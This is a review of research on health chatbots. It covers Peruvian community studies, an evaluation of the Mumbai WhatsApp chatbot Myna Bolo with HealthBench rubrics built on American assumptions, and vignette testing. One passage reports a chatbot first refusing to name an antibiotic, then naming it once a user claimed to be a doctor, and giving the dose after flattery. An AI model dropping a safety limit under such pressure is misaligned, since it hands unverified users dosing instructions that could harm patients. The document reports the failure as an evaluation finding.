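Participants often mentioned family, and not only as a source of advice. A woman in Lima said that clinics turn older people away if they come without their children. A participant in Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, described moving into her in-laws' house, where the older generation saw no reason to give birth in a health centre. Other stories were about the cost of medicine, the distance to a clinic, or thefts that left pharmacies without supplies. Peters and colleagues conclude that culture can't be separated from these conditions in practice. A chatbot that recognizes a patient's customs is of little help if it sends her to a clinic she can't reach.

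Participants wanted a chatbot to help patients between appointments, but many opposed letting it diagnose or prescribe. The chatbot's limit on prescribing was weak. It first refused to name an antibiotic for a doctor in Córdoba, but named one after the doctor mentioned their profession, and after some flattery it also gave the dose.

The results show what mattered to these participants, but not how common each view is. The idea that patients are more honest with computers came from professionals, so it is weak evidence of what patients do. Participants also had to speak Spanish, which excluded people who speak only an Indigenous language, of which Peru has 48.

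### Indian answers and American marking criteria

Myna Bolo is a WhatsApp chatbot that gives women in a poor community in Mumbai information about sexual and reproductive health. *Beyond the Rubric* (S. Dey and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it with HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has a rubric that lists criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and an automated grader awards the points.

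The researchers found 637 conversations about sexual and reproductive health and used the 330 that consisted of a single question. Myna Bolo answered 244 and declined the other 86, some because they concerned other countries or needed specialist knowledge. Its answers scored consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of them highly. Two reviewers familiar with the community then looked for the reasons.

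| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric required |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | Yes in India; a shawl gives privacy | American law and differences between countries |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish sold in India | Fish on American lists |
| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in public hospitals; prices in rupees | American insurance and prices in dollars |
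| How can a woman treat depression two weeks after giving birth? | Herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a doctor's visit | Examples of antidepressants |
| Is a period two weeks late normal? | Common causes; a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | A pregnancy test if sexually active |

The coil question is the clearest case of a faulty rubric, because dollar prices are useless to a woman in Mumbai. The late-period answer also deserved credit, since it recommended the same test without assuming that an unmarried woman was having sex.

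The other cases are less clear. The user who asked about breastfeeding did not give a location, so a general chatbot could reasonably be expected to mention that laws differ. Myna Bolo could assume India because it serves users there. The fish rubric also included naming species to avoid, such as shark, which people on India's coasts eat too. The depressed mother said she cried every day and asked for medicine. A chatbot may have good reason not to name drugs, but tea and warm milk do not treat depression. A better rubric would reward sending her to a doctor promptly and asking whether she had thought of harming herself.

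These examples show that some criteria were unfair, but not that unfair criteria caused most of the low scores. Dey and colleagues describe seven cases without counting how many of the 244 answers had the same problem. The reviewers and staff of the foundation that runs the chatbot were co-authors. HealthBench rewards long, detailed answers, while Myna Bolo keeps its answers short for women with limited literacy. Local criteria alone might not have raised Myna Bolo's scores much, since the Japanese revision of HealthBench barely changed the average score.

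The team suggests keeping HealthBench but adding criteria that depend on the region and carry a date. For instance, "mentions American law" could become "correctly states the current law where the user lives". The grader would need the user's location and an up-to-date source for the law.

### Finding a problem and finding its cause

Community studies can reveal problems that a tester would not have thought to look for, such as a clinic that turns away an older woman who comes alone. They are poor at finding the cause of a model's error. Two Samiksha questions differ in language, topic and family situation, so any of these could explain why one gets a worse answer. A vignette experiment can isolate the cause, but only among the details that the tester chose to vary. Neither kind of study measures whether patients end up healthier.

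A tester could turn a community's questions into vignettes. In one Samiksha question, a woman who had a caesarean six years ago says everyone is telling her to have another child. She and her husband agree, but she hopes for a vaginal birth and asks about the risks. The tester could remove the pressure from relatives, name the woman's religion, or do both. The risk that the old scar will tear is the same in every version, so that part of the answer should not change. Advice on dealing with the relatives belongs only in the versions that mention them. Clinicians could mark the answer on risk, and women from the community could mark the advice about relatives.
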